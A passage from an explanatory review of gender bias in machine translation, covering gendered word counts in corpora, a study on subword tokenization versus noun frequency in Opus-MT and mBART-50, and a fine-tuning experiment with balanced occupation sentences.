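| Spanish | 12.2 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 29.7 |
| French | 11.0 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 20.8 |
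| Italian | 13.1 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 30.1 |
| German | 14.4 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Czech | 11.7 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 45.4 |
| Polish | 17.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Russian | 10.7 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 21.0 |

Masculine words are more common in most of the columns, but Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers between languages, since the word lists are not equivalent. Spanish *padres*, for example, can mean "fathers" or "parents". In NTREX, the Czech and Polish texts are translations of the same news, yet the Czech text has more than twice as many masculine matches. Both texts describe the same people, so the difference must come from the word lists or the translators' choices.

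Comparisons within a language are safer than comparisons between languages. In German, feminine words outnumber masculine ones in web text but not in news text, so the kind of text can change which gender is more common.

Counts of words like "mother" and "father" are also a poor guide to how often occupation nouns are feminine. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) counted occupation nouns in OPUS-100, a sample of about a million sentence pairs per language from OPUS. For the occupations they studied, the German text had 1,351 feminine forms and almost ten times as many masculine ones. Gender-neutral forms with an asterisk, such as *Mechaniker\*in*, appeared only seven times.

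German speakers use masculine forms for men, for mixed groups and for people in general. All of these uses strengthen a translation model's link between the English word and the masculine form.

### Feminine nouns in pieces

A rare noun may also be harder to produce because the model has to write it in several pieces. Opus-MT and M2M-100 both use SentencePiece, a program that builds a vocabulary of tokens from the training text. Frequent words tend to get their own token, while the model assembles rarer ones from smaller pieces. M2M-100 probably splits more words, since its 128,000 tokens cover 100 languages, whereas Opus-MT models have up to 65,000 tokens and most cover only two languages.

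Suppose a German vocabulary contains the token *Mechaniker* (male mechanic) but has no token for *Mechanikerin* (female mechanic). The model has to write the feminine noun as *Mechaniker* + *in*. If it gives *Mechaniker* a probability of 90%, and then gives *in* a probability of 30%, the two nouns have these probabilities:

*Mechanikerin*: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

*Mechaniker*: 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

Both nouns begin with the same token, so the second token determines the gender. Splitting the nouns this way doesn't by itself favour the masculine. If the model had learned to give *in* a probability of 80% after an English *she*, the feminine noun would have been four times as likely as the masculine one.

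To study the effect of splitting, Eluz and colleagues examined translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew by Opus-MT and mBART-50:

1. Three native speakers per language suggested masculine and feminine translations of the 40 WinoBias occupations. The researchers accepted 67 pairs for German, 45 for Spanish and 54 for Hebrew.
2. They counted how many tokens each model needed for each noun.
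3. They counted how often each noun appeared in OPUS-100.
4. They calculated an F1 score for each noun from the models' WinoMT translations.

Feminine nouns usually needed more tokens than masculine ones. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine form often changes only the last letter instead of adding a suffix, as in *consejero* and *consejera* (adviser). In mBART-50, almost no feminine noun in any of the three languages was a single token.

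The next table shows how the difference in tokens between the two forms of a noun correlated with the difference in Opus-MT's F1 scores. A negative correlation means that the form with fewer tokens tended to have the higher score. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

| Forms compared | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
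| Masculine and feminine | −0.25 (p = 0.09) | −0.21 (p = 0.20) | −0.11 (p = 0.50) |
| Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical | −0.37 (p = 0.01) | −0.37 (p = 0.02) | −0.41 (p = 0.01) |

Only the correlations for stereotypes are clearly different from zero. But a noun's frequency could affect both its number of tokens and its score. In all three languages, more frequent nouns had fewer tokens and higher F1 scores. When Eluz and colleagues took frequency into account, they found no significant relationship between the number of tokens and accuracy. They conclude that a noun's frequency matters more than how it is split into tokens.

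This is reasonable, but with only 45 to 67 noun pairs per language, the test could have missed a small effect of splitting. The correlation with frequency also doesn't prove that frequency causes the errors. The researchers appear to have analysed masculine and feminine nouns together. Masculine nouns are more frequent, so anything else that favoured them, such as an encoder that loses the information in *she*, would also produce a correlation. Comparing common feminine nouns with rare ones would be a better test.

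Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2022), whom Eluz and colleagues cite, provide further evidence against splitting as a major cause. They tested Czech and German models that write one character at a time, so most feminine nouns take more steps than masculine ones. These models were about as biased as models with ordinary tokens.

### Experiments that change the training text

Eluz and colleagues also trained Opus-MT further on sentences of the form "He is the…" and "She is the…", with equal numbers of masculine and feminine occupation nouns. They changed only the embedding layer, which stores the vectors for the tokens. In another version, they first added every noun to the vocabulary so that the model would not split any of them. The table shows the scores of the original model and of the version with both changes.

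| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | 62.2% → 67.8% | 56.3% → 58.0% | 52.1% → 52.4% |
| ΔG | 9.6 → 1.1 | 16.4 → 14.0 | 12.3 → 10.4 |
| ΔS | 12.5 → 21.7 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 40.4 → 40.7 |
| BLEU | 31.4 → 29.1 | 42.8 → 38.3 | 36.0 → 35.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the training sentences. Eluz and colleagues report that the larger vocabulary reduced ΔG only slightly further in German, increased it in Spanish, and lowered translation quality. The rise in ΔS in German could again come from a weaker masculine default rather than stronger stereotypes.

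This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training text and then measured the result. But they changed more than the frequency of feminine nouns. Each sentence with *she* had a feminine translation, so the model was also trained to follow the pronoun. The occupations came from WinoMT, so the improvement may not extend to other nouns.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Turkish, accuracy rose even though the added text contained no feminine nouns in the target languages, which suggests that the rarity of feminine nouns is only part of the problem. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would need to train the same model several times, varying only the number of feminine nouns in sentences where the English gives no clue to gender.

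Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a lack of training text might also explain why debiasing changed Opus-MT's Ukrainian translations more than its others, but they did not vary the amount of text to test this. Vocabulary is another possible explanation. The debiasing method applies only to occupation words that are a single token, and each Opus-MT model has its own vocabulary, so the method may have changed more words in the Ukrainian model than in the others. Researchers could test the role of text by training an English-Russian model on only as much text as the Ukrainian model had, then applying the same debiasing method.
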